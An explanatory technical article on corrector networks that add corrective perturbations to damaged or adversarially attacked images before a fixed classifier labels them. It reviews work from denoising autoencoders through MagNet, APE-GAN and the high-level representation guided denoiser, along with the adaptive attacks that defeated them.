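# Defending image classifiers with generated corrective perturbations

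## Damaged images, and the choice between detecting and correcting them

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "truck" or "toucan". Classifiers that score very well on clean pictures can fail badly on damaged ones. The damage may be an accident of weather, optics or electronics, or an attacker may have worked it out pixel by pixel to cause a mistake. One family of defences leaves the classifier unchanged and puts a second network, called a corrector, in front of it. The corrector outputs a change, called a corrective perturbation, which is added to the damaged picture before the classifier labels it. If the correction works, the classifier gives the label it would have given the undamaged picture.

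### From pixels to a label

To a classifier, a picture is a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, a dataset of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, has pictures 32 pixels square with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers each. The network passes these numbers through a stack of layers. In the notation of Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, layer $i$ computes

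$$F^i(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\left(A^i F^{i-1}(x)+b^i\right)$$

where training has set the matrix $A^i$ and the vector $b^i$, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The outputs of the layers in between are the network's features, or activations. At the end comes one score per class. These scores are the logits, $Z(x)$. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one, and the label is the class with the largest: $f(x)=\arg\max_i Z(x)_i$. (Softmax keeps the order of the scores, so the logits alone settle the label.)

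Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems*, write the classifier as $f=c\circ g$, where $g$ extracts features from the image and $c$ assigns a label using only those features. A large change in the pixels is therefore harmless if the features stay roughly the same, while a tiny change can flip the label if it moves the features far enough.

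### Corruptions

Natural or accidental damage to an image is called corruption. The standard test for it is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They took the validation photographs of ImageNet, a large collection in 1,000 classes, and used algorithms to damage them in 15 ways at five levels of severity, for a total of 75 corruptions. They also made a CIFAR-10 version and designed one extra corruption type for each of the four groups into which they sorted the corruptions.

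| Group | The 15 standard types | Extra type |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | speckle |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness | spatter |
| Digital | contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression | saturation |

Some papers use the larger set of 19 corruptions. *Attention Consistency on Visual Corruptions for Single-Source Domain Generalization* (2022) lists them all, and Haque, Budnik and Yang (2022) count 95 in *CorrGAN* because they multiply the 19 by five.

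Most of the types of damage imitate problems that occur with real cameras. Gaussian noise appears in low light, impulse noise can come from bit errors, and frost forms on a lens. The images are still synthetic. For example, a standard graphics algorithm draws different fog for each image.

Hendrycks and Dietterich score a classifier on each corruption type by adding up its error rates over the five severities and dividing by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network. The mean of these scores over the 15 types is the mean corruption error. ResNet-50's improvement over AlexNet on clean images carried over only partly to corrupted ones. It makes 45% fewer errors on clean ImageNet images (23.9% against 43.5%), but its mean corruption error is 23% lower (76.7% of AlexNet's).

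In their protocol, Hendrycks and Dietterich say that researchers should not train on the benchmark's own corruptions, and should disclose it if they do, because earlier work had found that a network tuned on one kind of blur does not cope with other kinds. A corrector trained and tested on synthetic fog faces an easier task than they intended.

### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small change that an attacker chooses in order to make the classifier wrong. Hendrycks and Dietterich put the contrast with corruptions into two formulas. With $y$ for the true label, robustness to corruptions is an average over the corruptions $c$ that tend to occur, and adversarial robustness is a minimum over every change $\delta$ below some size $b$:

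$$\mathbb{E}_{c}\left[P(f(c(x))=y)\right] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_{\|\delta\|<b} P(f(x+\delta)=y)$$

Sampling is enough to estimate the average, but finding the minimum requires a search, and a search that misses it makes a classifier look more robust than it is.

The usual search follows the gradient. Let $L(x,y)$ be the loss, a number that is large when the classifier's output is far from the label $y$. Its gradient gives, for each pixel value, how the loss responds to a slight increase. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, keeps only the signs and moves every pixel value by the same amount $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction, in one step:

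$$x' = x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x,y)\right)$$

Goodfellow and colleagues explain why such small steps have such a large effect using a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs. If there are $n$ inputs and the weights have average size $m$, changing each input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign moves the output by $\varepsilon m n$. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, so their typical effect grows only with the square root of $n$. For a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 inputs, and weights of equal size, the aligned change moves the output by $3072\,\varepsilon m$, while random signs typically move it by about $55\,\varepsilon m$. This is why a classifier can tolerate visible sensor noise and still fail on a change too small to see.

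The iterative attack takes several smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as projected gradient descent, or PGD:

$$x'_{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\left(x'_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x'_t,y)\right)\right)$$

$\Pi_\varepsilon$ pulls any pixel value more than $\varepsilon$ from the original back within that limit. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) reports that this works better than the single step for the same $\varepsilon$. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, and the researchers conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better.

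The number $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues explain in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that the most common form lets the attacker alter every pixel, but none by more than $\varepsilon$. Other forms limit the total change, for instance the Euclidean distance between the two pictures. How large a change a given $\varepsilon$ allows depends on the pixel scale. In a well-known demonstration, Goodfellow and colleagues used an $\varepsilon$ of 0.007, which was one step of an 8-bit image after their network's conversion to real numbers; on a scale from 0 to 1, the same step is 1/255, or about 0.004. Their attacks on MNIST handwritten digits had a budget of 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale, or about 64 grey levels out of 255. Corruptions have no budget, and people can usually see them.

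### What the attacker knows

An attack also depends on how much its author knows about the system, and three levels recur in the literature on defences.

An oblivious attacker computes the perturbation on the bare classifier, unaware that any defence exists. Carlini and Wagner call this the zero-knowledge adversary. A black-box attacker can send images to the system and see its answers, but not its internals. This limited access can still be enough. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes attacks that use only the returned labels, often with fewer than 1,000 queries, and others in which the attacker trains a substitute network, attacks it, and uses the resulting perturbation against the original system. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the weights.

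The term "white-box" can mislead when a defence includes a corrector. An attacker who has every weight of the classifier $f$ but doesn't know that a corrector sits in front of it has white-box access to $f$, yet is oblivious to the defence. A paper's claim of success against "white-box attacks" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies which of the two networks the attacker had.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker constructs after the defence is complete, using knowledge of that defence and respecting only the agreed limits, such as the budget. To attack a corrector $r$ this way, the attacker replaces the loss on $x'$ in the PGD formula with the loss on $x'+r(x')$ and backpropagates through both the classifier and the corrector. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues,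 2020) advises more generally that an attack should include any pre-processing step if at all possible.

Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying the oblivious attacker on its own, and call a defence against one "an absolute bare-minimum". They cite Kerckhoffs' principle, that a designer should assume the enemy knows how the system works. This seems right for security claims. But fog does not adapt to the defence, so a corrector that fails under adaptive attack may still be useful in bad weather. Evidence about adaptive attacks and evidence about bad weather therefore need separate accounts.

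### Three responses

According to *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), most defences against adversarial perturbations train the classifier on attacked images, detect and reject such images, or "purify" the input before it reaches the classifier. Designers have the same three options for corruptions.

Retraining has the best record against attackers. Mądry and colleagues state it as a problem with two nested parts, in which $\theta$ stands for the classifier's weights and $\mathcal{S}$ for the changes within the budget:

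$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta\in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\right]$$

The inner part of adversarial training finds the worst perturbation for each training picture, and the outer part adjusts the weights to withstand it. NIST counts adversarial training among the few classes of defence that have proved resilient. It takes a lot of computation, because the attack has to run repeatedly during training, and it usually lowers accuracy on clean images. It also requires control over the classifier, which a firm lacks if it bought the classifier sealed inside a camera or reaches it over the internet. In *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wu, Wei and colleagues (2023) sort defences by the stage at which they act. In their last stage, when the finished model is already answering queries, the defender controls only the input, and so can either reject it or correct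 it.

The main reason to reject a suspect image is caution. If a person or a backup system can take over, giving no answer is safer than giving a wrong one. A detector also leaves the images it accepts unchanged, so the classifier treats them as before. Carlini and Wagner write that researchers turned to detecting deliberate attacks because classifying attacked images correctly had proved so difficult. But Carlini and Wagner got past all ten of the detectors they examined, and NIST now describes detection as no easier than building a defence. False alarms are a drawback even without an adaptive attacker.

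The case for correcting damaged images is strongest when the machine must act anyway. Haque and colleagues argue that detection is not enough for an autonomous vehicle, which needs a correct prediction to keep functioning. Their other example is a factory floor where steam from sanitising fogs the cameras that keep mobile robots away from workers. A robot that discards every foggy frame cannot locate the workers. A machine can stop instead, but stopping on a road is not always safe.

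A current investigation shows how hard detection can be in practice. In July 2026 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, wrote to Tesla about nine crashes in conditions such as glare, fog and airborne dust. The alleged defect, in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), is that the company's driver-assistance system failed to detect that its view had degraded and to warn the driver appropriately. Handing control to the driver is a reasonable plan only if the system detects the problem early enough for the driver to respond. The letter excludes conditions that the vehicle can clear itself, such as rain with the wipers, darkness with the headlights and stray light with a change of exposure. These measures are also corrections, but the vehicle makes them before the image is captured.

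Detection and correction are easy to combine. Haque and colleagues send a picture to their corrector only after a detector has rejected it. This leaves most clean images unchanged, which matters because altering a picture the classifier already gets right can't improve its label and may make it wrong. However, the corrector never receives the damaged pictures that the detector misses. In their tests, they also assume that misclassified pictures have already been identified, so their results don't measure the harm to clean images.

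### The goal in symbols

From here on, $x$ is the clean image, $x'$ the damaged one, $f$ the fixed classifier and $r$ the corrector. The corrector's output $r(x')$ is the corrective perturbation, and $x'+r(x')$ is the corrected image. The goal is

$$f(x'+r(x'))=f(x)$$

One way to reach this goal is to output $r(x')=x-x'$, which restores the clean image exactly, but any correction that makes $f$ return the original label is enough, even if the image still looks foggy or has acquired a strange texture. The correction can also be large. Undoing an adversarial perturbation requires changing each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$, but the difference between a foggy street and a clear one can be large across the whole image. A corrector without a detector in front of it also receives undamaged images, so it should satisfy $f(x+r(x))=f(x)$ too.

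Recovering the original prediction is not the same as finding the true label, because $f$ can be wrong on the clean image. ResNet-50 mislabels 23.9% of clean ImageNet pictures, so a corrector that recovered every original prediction would give it only 76.1% accuracy on damaged ones. Training such a corrector does not require labeled images, because the classifier's own output on clean images can serve as the target. But the difference between the two goals complicates comparisons between papers. Carlini and colleagues note that some researchers count an attack as successful only if the classifier labeled the clean image correctly, while others count any change of prediction. Hendrycks and Dietterich also measure consistency separately from accuracy, using a second benchmark, ImageNet-P, that tests whether a prediction stays the same under slight changes, regardless of whether it was correct.

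Many correctors borrow their training method from the generative adversarial network, or GAN. (The "adversarial" here refers to a contest between two networks in training and has nothing to do with attackers.) A generator $G$ turns an input $u$, often random noise, into an image. A discriminator $D$ receives real images and generated ones, and outputs the probability that an image is real. Both train on one quantity,

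$$\mathcal{L}_{GAN}=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\log D(x)\right]+\mathbb{E}_{u}\left[\log\left(1-D(G(u))\right)\right]$$

which training pushes up by adjusting $D$ and down by adjusting $G$. If all goes well, the process settles where the discriminator can hardly tell the generator's images from real ones. To make a corrector out of this, Haque and colleagues feed the generator the damaged image in place of noise and treat its output as the perturbation $r(x')$. The discriminator then compares $x'+r(x')$ with clean images. Its score reflects how much the corrected picture resembles a clean one, and the label that $f$ would give the picture does not enter into it.

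## 2014–2017: networks trained to restore clean pixels

The first correctors learned from pairs of images, one damaged and one clean, using a pixel-level loss that penalized every pixel where the output differed from the clean image. A suitable network, the denoising autoencoder, already existed. An autoencoder has an encoder that turns an image into an internal code, usually smaller than the image, and a decoder that turns the code back into an image. A denoising autoencoder receives a noisy image and learns to output the clean one.

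The autoencoder's appeal as a defence rests on the assumption that natural images lie on a thin, curved surface, called a manifold, among all possible grids of pixel values. Most of the other grids look like static. Damage pushes a picture off this surface, and the autoencoder should bring it back. *A Geometric Understanding of Denoising Autoencoder with Applications to Image Denoising* (2026) analyses the method under this assumption, for noise that is random and equally strong in every direction. Its experiments illustrate that reconstruction is more ambiguous near where manifolds cross. An attacker's perturbation is not random, so the theory doesn't guarantee that an autoencoder will remove it.

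### Denoising autoencoders as a defence

Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, trained an autoencoder to restore attacked MNIST digits. It compressed each digit's 784 pixels into 128 numbers, then reconstructed the image from them. The training data paired attacked digits with their originals, and also paired clean digits with themselves so that the autoencoder would leave clean input unchanged.

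Without the autoencoder, the four classifiers mislabeled at least 99.6% of the attacked test digits. With an autoencoder trained on attacks against the same classifier, the error was between 2.2% and 2.7%. When the training attacks came from a different classifier, the error was at most 9.2%. Error on clean digits rose by at most about 0.3 percentage points. Blurring the digits, a much simpler defense, left more than 43% of the attacked ones mislabeled. An autoencoder trained only on mild Gaussian noise, without any attacks, reduced the error to between 4.9% and 11.5%.

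Gu and Rigazio then treated the autoencoder and the classifier as one longer network and computed new attacks on the whole. These attacks succeeded with smaller changes than the classifier alone had required, so the first experiment with this kind of defence had already exposed its main weakness. For the convolutional classifier, the average distortion fell from 0.095 to 0.038. Gu and Rigazio suggested that the autoencoder had more blind spots with respect to the label because its training did not involve the classification task.

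### The MagNet reformer

Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, wanted a defence that did not depend on any particular attack, so they trained only on clean images. Detectors reject images that lie far from the manifold of natural images, and a "reformer" moves the rest towards it. The reformer is an autoencoder $ae$, trained to reproduce its input with a small mean squared error. At test time the classifier receives $ae(x')$ instead of $x'$. If the autoencoder has learned only to reproduce natural images, it should return a clean image almost unchanged and replace a slightly perturbed one with a nearby natural image.

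A network trained to copy its input could learn to copy everything, including perturbations. The MNIST reformer limits what it can copy by halving the digit's resolution and then restoring it. The CIFAR-10 reformer works at full resolution throughout, and Meng and Chen added a little Gaussian noise to its training inputs, which makes plain copying a poor solution.

The main detector uses the same kind of network to measure the distance between $x'$ and $ae(x')$, and rejects the image if the distance exceeds a threshold. On CIFAR-10, two further detectors compare the classifier's probabilities before and after the autoencoder. Meng and Chen found that the reformer handled the subtlest attacks best, while the detectors caught stronger ones, which lie further from the manifold. At some intermediate strengths, the reformer was already failing and the detectors were not yet reliable, though the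 combined score stayed above 80%.

That score counts an attacked image as a success if the system either labels it correctly or rejects it. On CIFAR-10 it reached 100% for one of the one-step attacks, even though the classifier mislabels 9.4% of clean images, which suggests that rejections account for a good part of the score. The scores are therefore a poor measure of how well the reformer corrects images. The effect on clean images is clearer. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 99.1% on MNIST and from 90.6% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10, including the clean images that the system wrongly rejected.

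Meng and Chen assumed that the attacker knew the classifier but not the parameters of the defence. When they gave the attacker the reformer as well, every attacked image fooled the defended classifier. They responded by training eight autoencoders and picking one at random as the reformer. An attack computed on one autoencoder reduced accuracy to about zero when the system picked the same one, but accuracy stayed above 90% when it picked another. The overall accuracy of about 81% is roughly what would result if the attacker's choice matched the system's one time in eight. The protection depended on the attacker not knowing which autoencoder was picked, since each one on its own was as easy to fool as before.

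### APE-GAN

*APE-GAN* (Shen, Jin and colleagues, 2017) returned to training on attacked images and added a discriminator. APE stands for "adversarial perturbation elimination". Each training pair consists of a clean image $x$ and a version $x'$ attacked with the one-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM). On a pixel scale of 0 to 1, the attack could change each pixel by at most 0.3 on MNIST, 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and 8/255 on ImageNet.

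The generator $G$ receives $x'$ and outputs a complete picture. For CIFAR-10, two layers reduce the resolution from 32 pixels square to 16 and then 8, and two more layers bring it back to 32. The smallest stage has 128 values at each of its 64 positions, or 8,192 numbers in total. The picture has only 3,072, so the network loses spatial resolution without having to compress the picture into fewer numbers. Shen and colleagues updated the generator twice for each update of the discriminator $D$, because $D$ otherwise learned too fast.

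The generator's loss has two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{APE}=0.7\,\mathcal{L}_{mse}+0.3\,\mathcal{L}_{adv}$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{mse}=\frac{1}{WH}\sum_{i=1}^{W}\sum_{j=1}^{H}\left(x_{ij}-G(x')_{ij}\right)^2 \qquad \mathcal{L}_{adv}=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[1-\log D(G(x'_n))\right]$$

Here $W$ and $H$ are the width and height of the picture and $N$ is the number of training pictures. The first term, the mean squared pixel error, ties the output to one particular clean image. But when several clean images could have produced the same input, the output with the lowest expected squared error is their average, which tends to be blurrier than any of them. The second term is large when the discriminator classifies the output as generated. It pushes the generator towards pictures that look natural, but on its own it would not penalise a natural picture of a different object.

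The weights of 0.7 and 0.3 don't show which term matters more, because the terms have very different sizes. If the generator returned a CIFAR-10 picture with its perturbation of 0.1 intact, the squared error would be at most 0.01, which adds 0.007 to the loss. An undecided discriminator, with $D=0.5$, adds about 0.2 per picture even without the constant. Training responds to the slopes of the terms and not to their sizes, so this isn't proof that the discriminator dominated. Shen and colleagues did not train a version without it, and their results therefore can't show how much it helped. (Their printed formula for the discriminator's own loss also rewards it for calling generated pictures clean, the opposite of what their text describes. A "1 −" seems to be missing.)

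Neither term contains the classifier $f$. Shen and colleagues present this as an advantage because the corrector can train without access to the classifier it will protect. Making the attacked image in each pair still requires the gradients of some classifier.

They tested the trained correctors on seven attacks. The table gives the percentage of images that the classifier mislabeled without the corrector and then with it.

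| Attack | What it keeps small | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (used in training) | largest change to any pixel | 96.3 → 2.8 | 77.8 → 26.4 | 72.9 → 40.1 |
| L-BFGS | Euclidean distance | 93.4 → 2.2 | 92.7 → 19.9 | 93.3 → 42.9 |
| DeepFool | Euclidean distance | 97.1 → 2.2 | 98.3 → 19.2 | 98.4 → 45.9 |
| Carlini–Wagner $L_2$ | Euclidean distance | 100 → 1.5 | 100 → 30.5 | 99.7 → 26.1 |
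| Carlini–Wagner $L_\infty$ | largest change to any pixel | 100 → 1.2 | 100 → 32.2 | 100 → 27.0 |
| Carlini–Wagner $L_0$ | number of changed pixels | 100 → 27.0 | 100 → 46.9 | 100 → 29.4 |
| JSMA | number of changed pixels | 97.8 → 38.6 | 94.1 → 38.3 | 98.7 → 45.0 |
| None (clean images) | – | 0.8 → 1.2 | 9.9 → 10.3 | 22.9 → 24.0 |

The rows are not strictly comparable because Shen and colleagues used different classifiers for different attacks. The classifier used for the Carlini–Wagner attack on CIFAR-10 mislabels 20.2% of clean images, so its 30.5% error after restoration is only 10.3 percentage points above its error on clean images.

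On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the defense was weak only against the two attacks that change few pixels. This is probably because those attacks can change each of those pixels a lot, while the attack used in training changed every pixel slightly. On ImageNet, however, the error after the few-pixel Carlini–Wagner attack was close to the error after the other two versions of that attack.

Error also rose with larger budgets. On MNIST, it was 2.8% at the training budget of 0.3 and 21.0% at 0.4. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 26.4% at the training budget of 0.1 to 45.2% at 0.2 and 63.4% at 0.4. On ImageNet, the budgets were much smaller, and error rose only from 38.0% at 4/255 to 42.4% at 16/255.

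The corrector could also make a better defence less effective. Shen and colleagues placed it in front of a CIFAR-10 classifier that had been trained on attacked images. At a budget of 0.1, the corrector raised the classifier's error from 12.2% to 23.7%, but at 0.3 it lowered the error from 73.7% to 53.7%.

Random Gaussian noise was the only corruption in these tests, and it had a fairly small effect on the classifiers even without correction. On ImageNet it raised the error from 22.9% to 25.2%, and the corrector reduced this to 24.5%. The results therefore provide very little evidence of how well APE-GAN would handle fog or blur.

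Shen and colleagues call their setting white-box, but they computed the attacks on the classifier without the corrector. The low error rates show that a network can learn to remove perturbations made without regard to it. In *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) soon defeated both APE-GAN and MagNet with attacks that took the defences into account.

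### Outputting a whole image or only a change

The correctors described so far output a whole picture. The alternative, residual output, is a network that outputs only the change $r(x')$, which a direct connection from the input then adds to $x'$. With a pixel-level loss, the two designs minimise

$$\|G(x')-x\| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|x'+r(x')-x\|$$

A whole-image network $G$ and a residual network can in principle do the same things, since any $G$ corresponds to a residual network with $r(x')=G(x')-x'$. But a whole-image network must learn to reproduce every edge and texture, including those that were never damaged, while a residual network only has to learn the correction that is added to the input.

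In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) argued that if some layers inside a classifier should ideally pass their input through unchanged, it is easier to push a residual to zero than to make a stack of nonlinear layers copy their input. The same reasoning makes "no change" an easy default for a corrector. Setting the weights and biases of its last layer to zero gives $r(x')=0$, and the classifier performs exactly as it did before, whereas a whole-image network would output a blank picture. This default is most useful for clean images and small perturbations, and least useful in dense fog.

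Zhang, Zuo and colleagues (2016), in *Beyond a Gaussian Denoiser*, compared the two outputs on the same 17-layer denoiser, which keeps the image at full resolution. The residual version learned faster and more steadily, and it removed noise better when combined with batch normalisation, a technique that rescales the values inside the network during training. This is the cleanest comparison of the two outputs because nothing else changed. However, the researchers thought residual output and batch normalisation worked so well together partly because the noise was Gaussian, and an attacker's perturbation has a different distribution.

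Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, measured how much a whole-image autoencoder can reduce accuracy and distort images. The classifier labeled 76.7% of clean ImageNet pictures correctly on its own, 58.3% behind the autoencoder and 75.3% behind a network with residual output. The autoencoder's pixel error was about 0.036 on both clean and attacked images, twice the 0.018 introduced by the weaker attack, which had a budget of 4 grey levels. Liao and colleagues attributed the autoencoder's error to the bottleneck between encoder and decoder, which can block the fine detail that a high-resolution picture needs.

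Their second network differed from the first in architecture as well as in residual output. It was a U-Net, which has extra connections that carry fine-scale features from each encoder layer directly to the decoder layer of the same resolution, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. The residual network still altered clean images, with a pixel error of 0.015 on them, and on some attacks it gave worse accuracy than the autoencoder despite its lower pixel error. The team entered a version of it in a 2017 contest, and *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) repeats their reasoning that predicting only the perturbation is easier than reconstructing the whole image.

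Li and He (2025), in *Back to Basics*, argue almost the reverse for diffusion models, which generate images by removing heavy noise in many steps. If clean images lie on a low-dimensional manifold, a network with limited capacity can still predict them, but to predict the noise it must preserve information about every pixel. They tested this by training a network 256 units wide on two-dimensional data embedded in a larger space. When that space had 512 dimensions, the network could still predict the clean data but failed completely to predict the noise.

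The two findings are compatible. A bottleneck loses detail from whatever passes through it, which is the picture in a whole-image network and the damage in a residual network. Any damage that a residual network misses stays in the picture, while a whole-image network erases the parts of the picture it misses. When the perturbation is faint and the photograph is sharp, leaving some damage usually does less harm than erasing detail. Heavy noise hides the detail anyway, so a whole-image network can do better there.

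Autoencoders are still used, for instance in *Autoencoder-based Denoising Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection* (2025). So are residual designs, such as *MAPE* (2026), which uses a U-Net to extract a perturbation from the attacked image and remove it. According to the paper, the extracted perturbation differs from the one the attacker added.

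## 2017–2018: corrections trained on the classifier's features and predictions

A pixel-level loss treats all pixel errors alike, but a classifier is much more sensitive to some patterns of error than to others. In 2017, three research groups began training correctors on the classifier's response to the corrected image. Depending on the design, the target was the classifier's features, scores or label for the clean image, or the true label.

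### Less noise, but more mistakes

Liao and colleagues turned away from pixel-level training because reducing pixel error did not reliably make the classifier more accurate. On ImageNet pictures attacked with a budget of 4 grey levels out of 255, their residual U-Net left less than half the pixel error of their whole-image autoencoder (0.0140 against 0.0359). But the classifier, Inception v3, labeled only 20.0% of the U-Net's pictures correctly, compared with 51.4% of the autoencoder's and 14.5% with no corrector. At a budget of 16 grey levels, the U-Net reduced pixel error from 0.0437 to 0.0164, but accuracy was 13.8%, slightly below the 14.4% without it.

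For example, suppose a toy classifier's score is a weighted sum of 10,000 pixel values, where every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. Its label is right if the score is positive, and the clean image scores +1.

- **The attack.** The attacker moves every pixel by 0.02 in the direction that lowers the score. Each pixel takes off 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, and 10,000 of them take off 2. The score is now −1, and the label is wrong.
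- **A corrector that removes 40% of the noise.** Each pixel is still off by 0.012 in the harmful direction. Together they take off 1.2, so the score is −0.2 and the label is still wrong.
- **A corrector that removes the attack but adds random errors.** Each pixel is now off by 0.03, with a random sign. The errors mostly cancel, and their typical total is 0.01 × 0.03 × √10,000 = 0.03. The score is about 1 ± 0.03, and the label is right.

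The last corrector has 2.5 times the pixel error of the one before it, and a pixel-level loss would rate it as worse. Write $\hat{x}=x'+r(x')$ for the corrected image and $e=\hat{x}-x$ for the error that remains. The pixel-level loss and the error in the score are

$$\sum_i |e_i| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Big|\sum_i w_i e_i\Big|$$

Only the second sum depends on the signs of the errors. Shrinking an attacker's noise by a constant fraction does not change the signs the attacker chose.

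Real classifiers have many layers, and each takes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, so noise that lines up with the weights can grow at every step. Liao and colleagues measured this growth by comparing the activations $f_l$ at layer $l$ for the corrected and clean images:

$$E_l=\frac{\|f_l(\hat{x})-f_l(x)\|}{\|f_l(x)\|}$$

They averaged this over 30 images attacked with a budget of 16. The noise the U-Net left was small in the pixels but grew from layer to layer of the classifier, which they call the error amplification effect. At the top layer, it was close to the disturbance from an uncorrected attack and far above that from random Gaussian noise.

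The autoencoder's errors consist largely of lost detail, so they are not random either, but they seem to do less harm per pixel than what remains of an attack. With the autoencoder, the classifier's accuracy on attacked pictures is 51.4%, not far below the 58.3% on clean ones, so most of the remaining loss comes from the autoencoder itself.

### The guided denoiser

Liao and colleagues solved this by keeping the U-Net and changing the loss. They call the result a high-level representation guided denoiser. One training step works as follows.

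1. The attacked image $x'$ enters the U-Net. Four of its five encoder blocks halve the resolution, and four decoder blocks restore it.
2. A last layer outputs the estimated noise with its sign reversed. This is the corrective perturbation $r(x')$, and adding it to $x'$ gives $\hat{x}$.
3. The corrected image $\hat{x}$ and the clean image $x$ both pass through the same classifier, whose weights are frozen.
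4. The loss compares the classifier's responses to the two images at a chosen layer:

$$\mathcal{L}=\|f_l(\hat{x})-f_l(x)\|_1$$

5. The gradient of this loss travels back through the frozen classifier to the U-Net, and only the U-Net's weights change.

The choice of $l$ gives different versions. If the loss compares the pixels themselves, the result is the pixel-guided denoiser, the U-Net that had done so badly. (Liao and colleagues shorten its name to PGD, which elsewhere means the projected gradient descent attack.) The feature-guided version compares the activations of the top convolutional layer, which hold richer information than the final scores. The logits-guided version compares the scores for the 1,000 classes. None of these needs labeled pictures. A class-label-guided version does, because it replaces the comparison with the ordinary classification loss $L(\hat{x},y)$ for the true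 label $y$. (CorrGAN later used hidden features too, for natural corruptions.)

For training, Liao and colleagues took 30,000 ImageNet pictures, 30 per class, and made seven attacked versions of each. They used one-step and iterative gradient attacks on three classifiers, separately and together, and drew the budget at random between 1 and 16 grey levels. They tested on 10,000 other pictures. In the table, "own attacks" are those computed on Inception v3, the classifier being defended, and "outside attacks" are those computed on Inception v4, which had no part in training. The numbers are percentages of correct labels.

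| Defence | Clean | Own attacks, ε = 4 | Own attacks, ε = 16 | Outside attacks, ε = 4 | Outside attacks, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7 | 14.5 | 14.4 | 61.2 | 41.0 |
| Pixel-guided | 75.3 | 20.0 | 13.8 | 67.5 | 55.7 |
| Feature-guided | 76.1 | 73.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 71.8 |
| Logits-guided | 76.2 | 75.2 | 69.2 | 75.1 | 72.2 |
| Class-label-guided | 74.9 | 75.8 | 73.2 | 74.5 | 71.1 |
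| Retrained classifier | 76.9 | 69.8 | 58.0 | 72.4 | 62.0 |

Logits guidance raised accuracy at the smaller budget from 20.0% to 75.2%, one percentage point below the same system's accuracy on clean images. Since the U-Net had the same architecture throughout, the improvement must come from the training loss. The disturbance at the top layer also fell nearly to the level that random noise causes.

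The last row is a classifier from *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), which was trained on attacks computed on several networks. Its training took about 200 passes over 1.2 million pictures, while the denoisers needed fewer than 30 passes over 210,000. Liao and colleagues concluded that learning to denoise is much easier than learning to classify and resist attacks at the same time. But the comparison favors the denoisers, because its attacks are all oblivious, as Liao and colleagues say in a footnote, and belong to the same gradient-sign family as the training attacks. Athalye and Carlini included the denoiser in the attack and reduced accuracy to 0% (*On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, 2018).

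At ε = 4, the class-label-guided system labeled 75.8% of the attacked pictures correctly but only 74.9% of the clean ones. Label leaking, which the paper describes elsewhere, might explain the higher accuracy on the attacked pictures. A one-step attack computed from the true label leaves traces of that label in the picture, and a corrector trained on labels could learn to use them. Liao and colleagues do not say whether that happened here.

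### Other classifiers and unseen classes

Liao and colleagues tested whether a denoiser trained with one classifier could protect another by placing the denoiser trained with Inception v3 in front of a ResNet. At ε = 16, with the attacks from the first test set, it raised the ResNet's accuracy from 38.4% to 71.7%, compared with 72.9% for a denoiser trained with the ResNet itself. On clean images, the Inception v3 denoiser lowered the ResNet's accuracy from 78.5% to 77.4%, while the ResNet's own denoiser lowered it to 78.4%. A defender without access to a classifier's internals could therefore train the corrector on a substitute.

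They also trained a denoiser on pictures from 750 ImageNet classes and tested it on the other 250. Accuracy on the attacked pictures rose from 15.4% to 73.9% at ε = 4, and from 15.3% to 65.7% at ε = 16. The denoiser must therefore have learned something about the attacks that does not depend on what the picture shows.

### Removing noise and adding some

The logits-guided denoiser's output has more pixel error than the attacked picture it received. Liao and colleagues plotted the change that the denoiser subtracted at each pixel against the change the attacker had added there. If the denoiser undid the attack perfectly, all the points would lie on a line with a slope of 1. The slope for the pixel-guided denoiser was below 1, so it removed only part of the noise. The slope for the logits-guided denoiser was above 1, and the points were widely scattered around the line.

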